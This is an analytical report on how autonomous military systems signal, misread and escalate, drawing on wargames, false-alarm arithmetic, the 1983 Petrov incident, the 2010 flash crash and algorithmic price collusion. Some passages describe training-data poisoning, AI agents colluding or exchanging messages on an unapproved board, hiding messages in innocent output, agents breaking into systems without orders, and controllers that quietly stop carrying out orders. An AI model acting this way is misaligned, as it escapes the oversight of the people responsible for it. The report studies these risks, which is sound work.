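A boat may slow down because it is broken or because it is waiting for the rest of its group, so slowing is ambiguous by itself. Players met the same problem with surveillance in *Algorithmic Stability*, a crisis exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in 2023. They wanted more reconnaissance near a rival, but recognised that the rival's warning software might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. Most thought the information was worth the risk. Restraint can be ambiguous too. In a simulated Taiwan crisis described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the team playing China invaded when it faced a cautious AI-led American side but backed down against a human-led one.

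B's sensors may also miss the signal. Fog can hide the lights, and a small boat's radar echo can disappear among the waves. People miss signals too. In a simulated war over Japanese islands, reported in the Long Term Strategy Group's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), the Chinese side moved its missile submarines as a signal, but the American side never saw them move. Submarines are a poor choice for sending a message because navies build them to stay hidden. A would make the same mistake if it mounted the distress lights where the boat's mast hid them from B.

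Even if the sensors pick up the lights, the classifier's training data may not include that pattern. Ships ordinarily carry a red light on their port side. Software trained on thousands of routine patrols and almost no breakdowns could mistake the two red lights for the side of a passing ship, and report high confidence in that label because none of its other labels fits better. Leys gives the harder example of a weapon that must distinguish an enemy soldier who is trying to surrender from one who is about to fire. Surrender and distress are both rare, so there are few recordings of either. CNAS (2024) adds that most militaries have relatively little experience operating uncrewed systems. A and B could exchange recordings of the agreed lights from different angles and in bad weather. B could also add an "unknown" label for patterns the software can't identify, which would alert an officer.

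Jamming blocks the radio message, so B has only the lights to rely on. Spoofing is more dangerous because B receives a clear signal that is false. The digital signature protects A's messages but does not cover public transponder broadcasts. A third party that wanted A and B to fight could broadcast a false position that puts one of A's boats inside the half-mile line. B's radar would show empty water there, but this can prevent a mistaken attack only if B's software checks the radar before firing.

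An opponent can also corrupt the classifier long before an encounter. ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* reported in 2018 that the EFF had warned of "data poisoning", in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a system's training data. Suppose B retrains its classifier every year on recordings from the strait. A could spend a year sending out boats that show distress lights and then drift harmlessly, until B's software learns to treat any boat showing those lights as safe. Classifiers have improved greatly since 2018, but a better one trained on the same recordings would learn the same error.

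People who rely on software for advice can be misled if the software is given false information. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) described a scenario from a RAND working group in which commanders launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that have received wrong information. Some players in the CSIS exercise wanted to mislead their rival this way, and discussed spoofing the software that helps its leaders analyse a crisis, to slow events down and gain an advantage. Others worried that attacking the rival's communications would make bad algorithms worse, because they would keep giving advice based on old data. Either attack could also prevent the rival from understanding the next message, which might be an offer to stop.

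A message received without error can still mean different things to the two sides. Suppose A updates its message format so that fault code 3 means "cannot slow", while in B's older version it means "cannot steer". A's boat reports code 3 and then turns away to avoid a collision. B's controller detects a controlled turn by a boat that supposedly can't steer, and classifies the report as a trick. A version number in each message would reveal the mismatch. An uncrewed boat also has no lookout, as Breaking Defense notes, so an officer who expects someone to answer his signal lamp may mistake silence for refusal.

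Finally, B's officer may look for a human reason behind something that software did. A's navigation program might send a boat close past B's group because that is the shortest way home. The officer may wonder why an admiral would order this and decide that A is testing him. Defense One (2025), discussing AI players in wargames, observes that people are naturally good at reading other people but often struggle to interpret the actions of machines. Leys warns that in a crisis, a mistake by one side's weapon could lead the other side's commanders to miscalculate. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study with 107 national security experts, gave players a scenario in which an autonomous weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. An officer who has seen many software faults may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a deliberate attack as another fault.

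### False alarms and missed warnings

These failures can lead B to see hostility in a harmless act or to miss a real warning. Suppose A fires a flare to tell B's boats that they are about to enter waters that A will defend. If B's software labels the flare as a fishing boat's, B's boats cross a line that A had openly announced, and A's response surprises B.

As in Schelling's warning system, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, and only better sensors can reduce both at once. A detector usually gives each contact (any vessel it is tracking) a score for how much it resembles an attacker, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless boats. The same trade-off applies to flares. If B's boats turned back at every flare, they would never ignore one of A's warnings, but any fisherman with a flare could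 also turn them back.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 contact in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless contacts. In a million contacts, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless contacts. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be for real attacks.

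The manufacturer might never notice if it tested the detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless contacts, because 99% of the alarms in that test would be right.

The false alarms also wear down the officer who has to check them. If B's controller tracks 100 contacts a day, the officer will see about one false alarm a day and one real attack roughly every 100 days. An officer who cancels every alarm without looking will be right about 99% of the time but will miss the real attack.

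A second, independent check makes alarms much more reliable. Suppose B confirms each radar alarm with a heat-sensing camera that has the same error rates, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the radar's. The camera confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about half of the confirmed alarms are real. However, B misses one more attack in every 100. B could instead raise the alarm when either sensor flags a contact, which would catch nearly every attack but almost double the number of false alarms.

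A second check helps much less if it uses the same data as the first. If B runs a second program on the same radar track, and both programs mistake the same wave patterns for a fast boat, the second will repeat every false alarm. The officer then sees two warnings and feels more certain, although the chance of an attack is still 1%. Even if the second program repeated only half of the first one's false alarms, a joint alarm would be right only about 2% of the time.

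The table gives the results for a million contacts, 100 of which are attacks.

| How B's controller raises an alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Original threshold (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Sensitive threshold (catches all, wrongly flags 5%) | 0 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
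| Original threshold, confirmed by an independent check | 2 | 100 | About 50% |
| Original threshold, confirmed by a check with identical mistakes | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |

Sensors that look independent may share a weakness. A radar and a camera on the same boat both depend on the boat's heading estimate, so an attacker who corrupts that estimate can cause errors in both. The avoidance turn described earlier is a better second check because the intruder's response adds evidence that was not in the first radar track.

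An alarm is also more likely to be right when attacks are more common, as they are in a crisis. Suppose tension raises the share of attackers to 1 contact in 20. A single alarm from the original detector is then right 84% of the time, far above the 29% at which firing became the better choice in the earlier example. But if heavy jamming also sends many harmless boats off course, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of harmless boats as a result, an alarm is right only 21% of the time and B does better to hold fire. B's officer can't look up either the share of attackers or the new error rate. A detector with excellent results in peacetime may therefore be least reliable in a crisis, when B most needs it.

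### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports a wargame about signals between forces that both use autonomous systems. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions.

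*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame in which players representing the United States and Japan switched their air defences to full autonomy and linked them together to show China their resolve. North Korea then unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan. The linked system engaged the missile and also fired back at North Korea, escalating the crisis.

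RAND counts the episode as inadvertent escalation, though it was also partly an accident, since no player had decided to attack North Korea. The system identified the missile correctly, but the players had chosen its setting with China in mind and had not worked out how it would affect anyone else. B could make the same error if it set its boats to fire automatically to impress A, without considering that a third country's boat might stray into the strait.

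The setting may not have impressed China much either. According to an account of the game from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the American and Japanese fleets held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences on full autonomy, and China simply watched. Such a setting is hard for a rival to check, as are the autonomy markings proposed for uncrewed craft. Konaev and colleagues add that supervised and full autonomy hardly differ when events move too fast for the supervisor, and they doubt that a distrustful rival would believe a threat based on the setting. A military could announce which setting is on, but it could just as easily make a false announcement.

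The Chinese side also had trouble being understood. Its AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. This bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and later shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that China may have thought these attacks carried little risk because nobody died. The United States and Japan found them unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew. China answered with a missile attack on both fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties.

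Wong says that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", which agrees with Lin-Greenberg's finding that governments respond more mildly to the loss of a machine. But that restraint had a limit, because the attacks on machines led step by step to an attack on people. Neither side had told the other how many machines it would tolerate losing.

RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. A plausible reason is that a side often de-escalates by not acting, for example by leaving a damaged ship alone, which gives a detector built to find threats nothing to detect.

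RAND's researchers also considered how the risk of escalation depends on who makes the decisions and who is in danger. They expected escalation to be least likely where people decide and machines do the fighting, as was mostly true of the American and Japanese side, and most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as was mostly true of China. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, however, the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting while China chose when to escalate. A government that values the initiative may therefore see RAND's finding as a reason to automate its decisions.

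One game can show that such a sequence is possible and which decisions led to it, but not how likely it is, because different players might have left the air defences under human control. No military had an AI commander like the one in the game, so people must have made the machines' decisions too. Even so, games are good at producing discoveries like the North Korean missile. Wong cites Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

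### What the CSIS exercise tested

CSIS researchers objected that arguments about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody had tested them. To test these arguments, the researchers recruited 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, and randomly divided them into two groups.

All the players advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. Both groups received the same briefing, except that one was told how far Purple State had built AI into its forces and decision-making, and the other was told that this was unknown. Purple State's moves followed a script so that both groups faced the same events. The moves escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to limited strikes and then to widespread attacks with conventional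 weapons.

The two groups showed no statistically significant difference on most measures. Both combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military steps, applied similar pressure overall, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. Players who didn't know about the rival's AI made more diplomatic contacts to reduce the uncertainty, rather than panicking.

The two groups signalled differently. In the first round, players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times for players who didn't know. The informed players expected the rival's software to detect a weak signal. Medium-strength moves meant to test the rival made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices, compared with 36% of the informed group's. After the widespread attacks in the third round, the uninformed group also chose significantly more aggressive conventional strikes.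 Its players argued for escalating to end the fighting.

This result matters in the strait because A can rely on a small signal, such as a boat turning its bow away, if it knows that B's software can recognise it. If A doesn't know, it may send a stronger signal that is easier to mistake for an attack. A and B could tell each other which signals their software can recognise. This would take little effort and reveal less than most other disclosures they might consider.

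CSIS's exercise only weakly supports its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. With 29 players, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect, so a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The researchers acknowledge the small numbers and would have liked more players from outside the United States.

The CSIS experiment varied only what people knew about a rival's AI, and no machine in it read a signal or fired a weapon. The escalation in RAND's game came from a machine that acted before its owners could reconsider, which could not happen in the CSIS experiment. The two results are therefore compatible. Experienced people may stay calm when they learn that a rival has AI, but their own automated defences may still do something that none of them wanted.

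The CSIS players also made a good argument against the fear that software will constantly mistake ordinary military activity for preparation for war. Wars are rare, so a program that learns from past patterns should treat extra surveillance as routine, because it nearly always has been. Such a program raises few false alarms, but it is also likely to treat a real warning as routine, since the weeks before a surprise attack may look like many earlier weeks of exercises. Its designers could make it more sensitive, but that would bring back the false alarms.

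### What human doubt adds

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty, monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missiles (World Economic Forum, 2018). A satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for five missiles. Petrov judged that the alarm was false and overrode it. NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* probably goes too far in claiming that his judgement alone stood between a false alarm and nuclear war, because his superiors and the Soviet leadership would also have had to believe the warning.

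Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. A programmer could build all three considerations into software, but only by thinking of them beforehand, whereas Petrov could think of them during the alert.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that replacing human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition with software in strategic decisions will be fundamentally destabilising. The events of 1983 support him on critical thinking but are weaker evidence about intuition, since Petrov admitted that he had not been sure. If five real missiles had been coming, the same doubt would have led him to dismiss a real warning, and one correct judgement doesn't show how often officers are right to doubt an alarm.

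Others expect machines to misread signals less often than tired or frightened people do. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020) states that defensive systems can increasingly detect, analyse and respond to attacks faster and more effectively than human operators. But this claim is about attacks, and a system that is good at stopping missiles may still be poor at recognising a harmless boat.

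The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 is stronger evidence in favour of automation. The American military investigation found that the data recorded by Aegis showed the airliner climbing, although The Forge blames Aegis for misidentifying it. Aegis had measured the altitude correctly, but crew members under stress reported that the aircraft was descending towards their ship. Software comparing two altitudes would not have made that mistake.

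During the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft greatly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a small error rate per aircraft could produce a fatal mistake. Operators were unlikely to catch such a mistake because, Leys notes, they were trained to trust the software when threats moved too fast for a person to judge.

People and machines worked together in each of these cases, so none of them compares the two at the same task. A fair test would show the same recorded encounters to experienced crews and to automated controllers, with a few simulated attacks hidden among thousands of harmless contacts, and count both missed attacks and false alarms. It would have to include tired crews on long watches, as well as jammed and spoofed data. Navies already have suitable recordings, including videos collected for incident reviews. No such comparison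 for encounters between rival forces appears to be public.

Existing evidence suggests that software is better at measurements, such as whether an aircraft is climbing, and that people are better at noticing when a warning makes no sense. But a person can notice this only with information the software hasn't already used. If B's officer sees only the controller's radar picture and its label, he can only recheck the same data. A direct line to A's duty officer, or a lookout on a nearby ship, would give him independent information.

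## Unintended spirals and unauthorised cooperation between automated systems

Two automated systems can do damage together even when neither misreads the other. In April 2011 a researcher tried to buy her laboratory another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the two new copies were listed at more than $1.7 million each. The head of the laboratory watched the prices for more than a week and worked out why, as described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011).

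A different bookseller listed each new copy, and each used a program to set its price. Once a day, the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. A few hours later, the second program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than any rival. The second probably had no copy and needed a margin to cover buying one if a customer ordered it. Both rules made commercial sense, and both programs followed them exactly. On 18 April the price reached $23,698,655.93.

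The first seller then cut its price to $106.23, and the second program followed with $134.97. But *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. Whoever corrected the price had apparently left the rules that raised it in place.

### When a spiral grows

Together, the two programs raised the price by about 27% a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), so it doubled roughly every three days. At that rate it would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to the peak.

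The same calculation works for any two systems that respond in proportion to each other. If A's response is *a* times what B last did, and B's is *b* times what A last did, one full exchange multiplies the level by *a* × *b*, and *n* exchanges multiply it by (*a* × *b*)ⁿ. The level grows if *a* × *b* is greater than 1, shrinks towards zero if it is less than 1, and stays the same if it equals 1.

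One moderate system is not enough to prevent a spiral. The first bookseller always set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, but prices still rose because the rival charged 27% more than the first. To stop the rise, the first seller would have had to charge less than 79% of the rival's price. Retaliation meant to match the damage suffered is also risky. If A and B are each designed to inflict only as much damage as they have suffered, but each overestimates its own damage by 10%, the damage grows by 21% every time both have retaliated.

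Suppose the controllers in the strait exchange fire once a second, and each exchange is 10% larger than the one before. After 10 seconds they are firing 2.6 times as much as at the start, and after a minute about 300 times as much. An officer who needs 30 seconds to understand the alarm and order a halt gives the order when they are already firing 17 times as much as at the start.

Neither owner would necessarily discover such a spiral in testing. Suppose A's controller returns 1.2 times the fire it receives, and A's engineers test it against a simulated opponent that returns 0.8 times. The product is 0.96, so the fire always dies away. If B's real controller returns 0.9 times, the product is 1.08, and 60 exchanges increase the fire about a hundredfold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons that do well in individual tests could still produce catastrophic outcomes when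 deployed together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) finds that developers still test AI systems in isolation and calls for tests of how systems interact. Rival militaries will not test their controllers against each other, so each has to choose a response that is safe against a range of opponents.

### Travel time and limited ammunition

Weapons can't sustain one exchange per second for long. A boat at 30 knots needs a minute to cover half a nautical mile, and a drone flying at 100 knots from a base 50 miles away takes half an hour to arrive. If each exchange took ten minutes, the 300-fold increase would take ten hours, long enough for the governments to call each other.

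Ammunition also runs out, though a larger stock delays this less than one might expect. If each side fires one shot in the first one-second exchange and increases its fire by 10% in each later exchange, a stock of 200 shots lasts 32 seconds and a stock of 2,000 lasts 56 seconds.

Running out of ammunition limits the damage only if the controllers can't turn to other weapons. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine governments that write "red lines" into their drone fleets and tighten them during negotiations to look tough. When one side crosses a line, the other's drones attack automatically and cross a deeper line, which triggers a larger attack. Leaders struggle to reverse the process, partly because doing so makes them look weak to their own citizens. The scenario ends in a global war that kills almost everyone.

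That ending requires fleets of tens of millions of drones and leaders who fail to stop them, and Critch and Tsimerman offer it as a possibility rather than a forecast. The chain of red lines could start much smaller. If A's controller may answer the loss of five boats by striking B's coastal radar, and B's may answer that strike by attacking A's port, the conflict can spread beyond the boats before either side runs out of them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues more generally that automatic retaliation could turn a false alarm into full-scale war before people intervene. A government can stop this escalation by limiting its controllers to the boats already in the strait and requiring a person to approve the use of any other weapon.

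Automation can also slow a fight down. Horowitz and colleagues expect machine speed to shorten the time for decisions, but they also think autonomous systems could allow more time, for instance by making military communications harder to disrupt. Interception can also provide time. If a controller shoots down an incoming drone without firing back, the other side's controller has no attack to respond to, and the defending commander can wait to see whether a second drone follows.

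### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-recorded spiral among automated systems was in the American financial markets. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. It therefore sold faster as other traders bought and sold more.

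Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were mostly passing the same contracts around. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

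At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price outside a preset range of six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not buy or sell. The exchange then reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier level. FOW adds that the investment firm's program kept selling after the pause, until 2:51, while the price was rising.

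Accounts of the cause differ. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law commentary by an army officer and two academics, calls the high-frequency programs the "primary drivers". Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every account's trades, found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Together with the other short-term dealers, these traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, plays down the role of the large seller, which accounted for under 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but it and Kirilenko and colleagues agree that nothing in the E-mini market had to malfunction for the crash to happen, so replacing one faulty program would not have prevented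 it.

The pause also protected only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. American markets later introduced pauses for individual shares. A pause that applied only to boats would leave a similar gap if the same two states' cyber defences were still attacking each other.

### A pause between enemies

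Paul Scharre, who compared flash crashes to a possible "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, pointed out in a 2018 CNAS article that battlefields have no circuit breakers. A financial exchange can halt all traders at once, so no trader loses by stopping. It can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, whereas nobody can undo the sinking of a boat. When prices fall too far, some investors profit by buying, which helps end the fall, but outsiders don't profit from ending a gunfight in the strait.

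The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes to replace the exchange with a treaty. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on changes such as growing numbers of combatants, new fronts and new kinds of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, software in every autonomous system would pause or scale back attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could follow the fighting. But A and B would each calculate the measure from their own sensors, so in a confused fight A's figure might pass the limit a minute before B's, and A would stop while B was still firing.

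Simpler limits would rely on things each controller can count for itself. In the table, A's boat fires 10 shots by mistake. Each controller responds after 10 seconds with 1.5 times as many shots as it has just received, and each group carries 3,000 shots.

| Rule in both controllers | Shots fired by both sides after 2 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | About 3,900 | 6,000, which is all they have |
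| Response cap: at most 20 shots per reply | 245 | About 1,200 |
| Mandatory delay: wait 60 seconds before each reply | About 48 | About 1,700 |
| Proportionality limit: reply with 0.8 times the shots received | About 47 | 50 |
| Mutual stand-down: stop once the total passes 50 | About 81 | About 81 |

The cap stops the replies from growing, but the two sides keep firing until a person intervenes. The delay gives officers a minute before each reply, but if they don't act, the fire still grows, only more slowly. A proportionality limit below 1 ends the exchange without human intervention if both sides adopt it. If only B adopts a limit of 0.8 while A still answers at 1.5, the product of the two ratios is 1.2 and the spiral continues. B could end it alone only by answering with less than two-thirds of A's fire.

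The stand-down ends the fight soonest but depends on both sides counting shots correctly. If A's controller fails to count some shots, it will still be firing when B's stops. Shots already in the air when the pause begins will land during it, so each controller should ignore hits in the first few seconds of the pause. Combining the cap with the 0.8 limit would be more robust, since neither requires the two totals to match.

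An opponent can exploit such limits if they are published. Eisen and his colleagues could predict the booksellers' next prices to five digits, and they soon began to think of ways to profit from this. Similarly, if B knows that A never answers with more than 20 shots, B can fire 100 and expect only 20 back. A could instead announce only that its replies to small attacks will be smaller than the attack, and that an officer will decide how to answer a large one. This would confine any loss of deterrence to incidents in which few boats are at stake.

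*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recommends using an autonomous incidents agreement as a forum for sharing information about deployments. The two sides could use the forum to compare how their controllers responded in past incidents, without revealing their code.

### Why neither side may pause first

Two sides can both want a pause and still keep firing. If the losses are the same as in the surprise-attack example, with pausing in place of holding and firing in place of striking, A does better to pause only if it thinks the chance that B will keep firing is below 2/7. In the middle of a gunfight, A will probably think the chance is much higher.

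A shorter pause is less dangerous to the side that pauses alone. If A saw that B was still firing and resumed after five seconds, losing only 6 rather than 10, the threshold would rise to 2/3. A could then pause even if it thought B was more likely than not to keep firing.

Five seconds is too short for an officer to do anything useful, but the controllers could extend the pause as long as neither side fired. If the pauses started at 5 seconds and doubled each time, the sixth would end more than five minutes after the first began. By then, an officer on each side could have assessed the situation and spoken to the other side's duty officer. An attacker might observe the short pauses and strike during the longest one, so each side should keep its sensors running and its boats moving throughout, and remain free to shoot down incoming weapons.

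A pause can also reward whoever moved first. If A's boats seize a disputed islet and the fighting triggers an automatic pause, B can't retake the islet until the pause ends. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that its plan could favour aggressors, and suggests measures to detect subtler attacks and let defenders respond in proportion. It argues that short-term tactical defeats would be worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a war. A government that had just lost territory might disagree, but it would find a five-minute pause much easier to accept than one that lasted until negotiations ended, because it could still act before A had fortified the islet.

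Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, conclude that autonomous weapons are bound to make crises less stable and escalation more likely. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. Controllers that respond with less force than the attack make small accidents die out faster than angry commanders might. But each government has to choose that setting in peacetime, when a more aggressive one seems to deter better and has no downside.

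### Automated cyber defence

Spirals are more likely between computer networks than between boats, because an exchange can take a fraction of a second and a program can easily send another thousand messages. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, reports that he expects AI to spread faster and more dangerously in cyberwarfare than in physical war, where logistics slow everything down.

Suppose A's defensive program notices unusual traffic from one of B's networks and sends probes to identify the source. B's program detects the probes, treats them as reconnaissance and sends slightly more of its own. If a full exchange takes a tenth of a second and the number of probes grows by 1% each time, there are about 390 times as many probes after a minute. Neither program has broken into anything, but officials on both sides see what looks like the start of a large attack.

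More probes do not necessarily cause more damage, because a program has to find a weakness to break into a computer, and it can't create weaknesses at will. Wilson and Donnelly's *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (2026) says that fully autonomous cyber warfare between AI systems does not yet exist, though programs already detect intruders, isolate infected computers and repair software. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that autonomous attack is closer than the paper implies, since AI agents carried it out without being ordered to. There is no publicly known case of two states' automated defences provoking each other into a spiral of probes.

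Each government can reduce this danger on its own. A program that responds only inside its own network, by blocking traffic or disconnecting a computer, gives the opposing program little to respond to, so the product stays near zero. Each government could let its programs respond this way freely, limit the number of probes they may send abroad per minute, and require a person to approve anything that changes a foreign computer. Defenders would lose little, since most of their work is on their own machines.

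Wilson and Donnelly warn that an automated defence may overreact to harmless events and cause failures that spread through a network. If state A's program disconnected several of its military networks at once, state B might mistake this for a precaution before an attack. A should therefore make sure that no automatic response can cut the line its officers would need to explain to B what had happened.

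### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Programs that adapt to each other can also start cooperating without anyone ordering it. Hammond and colleagues call this collusion when people want the systems to compete, and they treat it as a failure alongside conflict. The best-known evidence comes from pricing.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which learning programs set prices for rival firms. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. At first it tried many prices at random, and it updated the table after each round. Although the programs could not send messages and nobody had told them to cooperate, they learned to charge well above the competitive price, but usually less than a monopolist would.

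To test whether the high prices came from collusion or from poor learning, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Each program had learned to punish price cuts, which kept the other from undercutting it.

These simple programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market that hardly changed. Two groups of boats that met ten times a day would need more than 80 years to meet 300,000 times. Language models may learn much faster because their training data already contain a great deal about competition and retaliation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let agents based on GPT-4 set prices, and the agents raised them above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.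 At ten encounters a day, that would take some weeks. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. The result shows that such behaviour is possible, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is a poor guide to how a current model would behave.

### Restraint that nobody ordered

The same incentives could keep opposing boats apart. Suppose each controller in the strait can stay on its own side or intrude, with the same values as in the earlier jamming example. Each side gets 3 per patrol if both stay and 2 if both intrude, while a side that intrudes alone gets 4. Suppose B's controller has learned to answer an intrusion by intruding on the next three patrols, and A's best response is to intrude on those patrols too. A's controller then gains 1 from the first intrusion but loses 1 on each of the next three patrols. If it has learned this pattern,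 it stays on its own side, even though the boats have exchanged no messages and no commander has agreed to a boundary.

Soldiers have done something similar. Political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes quiet sectors of the Western Front in the First World War, where each side shelled the same spots at the same times so that the other could take cover. Because the artillery kept firing, headquarters could believe that the fighting was continuing. Commanders broke up these arrangements by ordering raids, which were harder to fake because a successful raid brought back prisoners or other proof.

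Controllers could also avoid each other without cooperating, because their owners penalise losses too heavily. Suppose A's controller earns 2 points for a patrol close to B's group, with a 5% chance of losing a boat. If engineers set the penalty for a lost boat at 10 points, the average penalty per patrol is 0.5 points and the controller makes the patrol. If they raise it to 50, the average is 2.5 points and the boats stay away. The engineers meant only to reduce losses, but they have in effect cancelled an order to patrol, and the monthly report shows no losses and no failures.

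An opponent can exploit one kind of restraint more easily than the other. If A's boats stay away because they have learned that B's will do the same, they will respond when B intrudes, but if they stay away only to avoid losses, B can take over the strait without a fight. B might even teach A's boats to keep out of the eastern half by ramming any that enter, if A's controller keeps learning at sea. A's engineers can test which kind of restraint they have with the pricing researchers' method, by making simulated B boats intrude and checking whether A's controller changes its behaviour.

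Commanders would often welcome either kind in peacetime. A government that wants its boats in the strait mainly to maintain a claim loses little if they keep a mile from the other side's, which is close to what encounter rules call for. The same behaviour is disobedience if A has ordered its boats to escort a merchant ship through B's side and they turn back each time B's boats appear. They turn back because the score they follow leaves out part of the order, but the ship is as unprotected as if a crew had deliberately refused to escort it.

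Cooperation between opposing boats need not be judged in the same way as collusion in markets. Collusion between sellers costs customers money, while fishermen in the strait would be safer if the two groups of boats left each other alone. But a government answers for what its forces do, and it can't rely on restraint that it doesn't know about. It also can't assume that controllers will communicate only through channels it has approved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had exchanged messages on a message board that nobody had approved. Rival states did not build those agents, so the test is weak evidence of whether enemies' controllers would do the same. However, Hammond and colleagues list messages hidden in innocent-looking output among the possible means of collusion, and a boat could hide one in small changes of speed.

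A's commanders should therefore compare where the boats went with where they were ordered to go, instead of counting losses or completed patrols. They should also stop the controller from learning at sea and retrain it ashore, where engineers can test each new version before release. The boats will then adapt more slowly to new tactics, and some commanders will resent this in a war.

If both governments approve of the habit they find, they can make it an explicit rule, such as a minimum distance that applies until either side gives notice. Commanders can order their controllers to stop applying a written rule, but they have no such way to turn off a learned habit. A might discover the habit only in the first hours of a war, when its boats turned away from the enemy.

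## How language models signal and respond in simulated crises

Navies don't publish how their autonomous controllers behave towards an opponent's controllers. The closest public experiments use general-purpose language models, the software behind chatbots, to play the leaders of rival states or their advisers. A model reads a description of a crisis, often with a record of the other side's moves, and writes a choice and the reasons for it.

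A patrol boat's controller, by contrast, follows tracks and applies firing rules within seconds, and it seldom needs prose. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) timed 15 language models at high reasoning settings in a two-player war game. Six averaged more than 180 seconds per turn, which is all the time B has in the strait before A's runaway boat reaches the firing line. Delays at the companies serving the models may explain part of those turn times.

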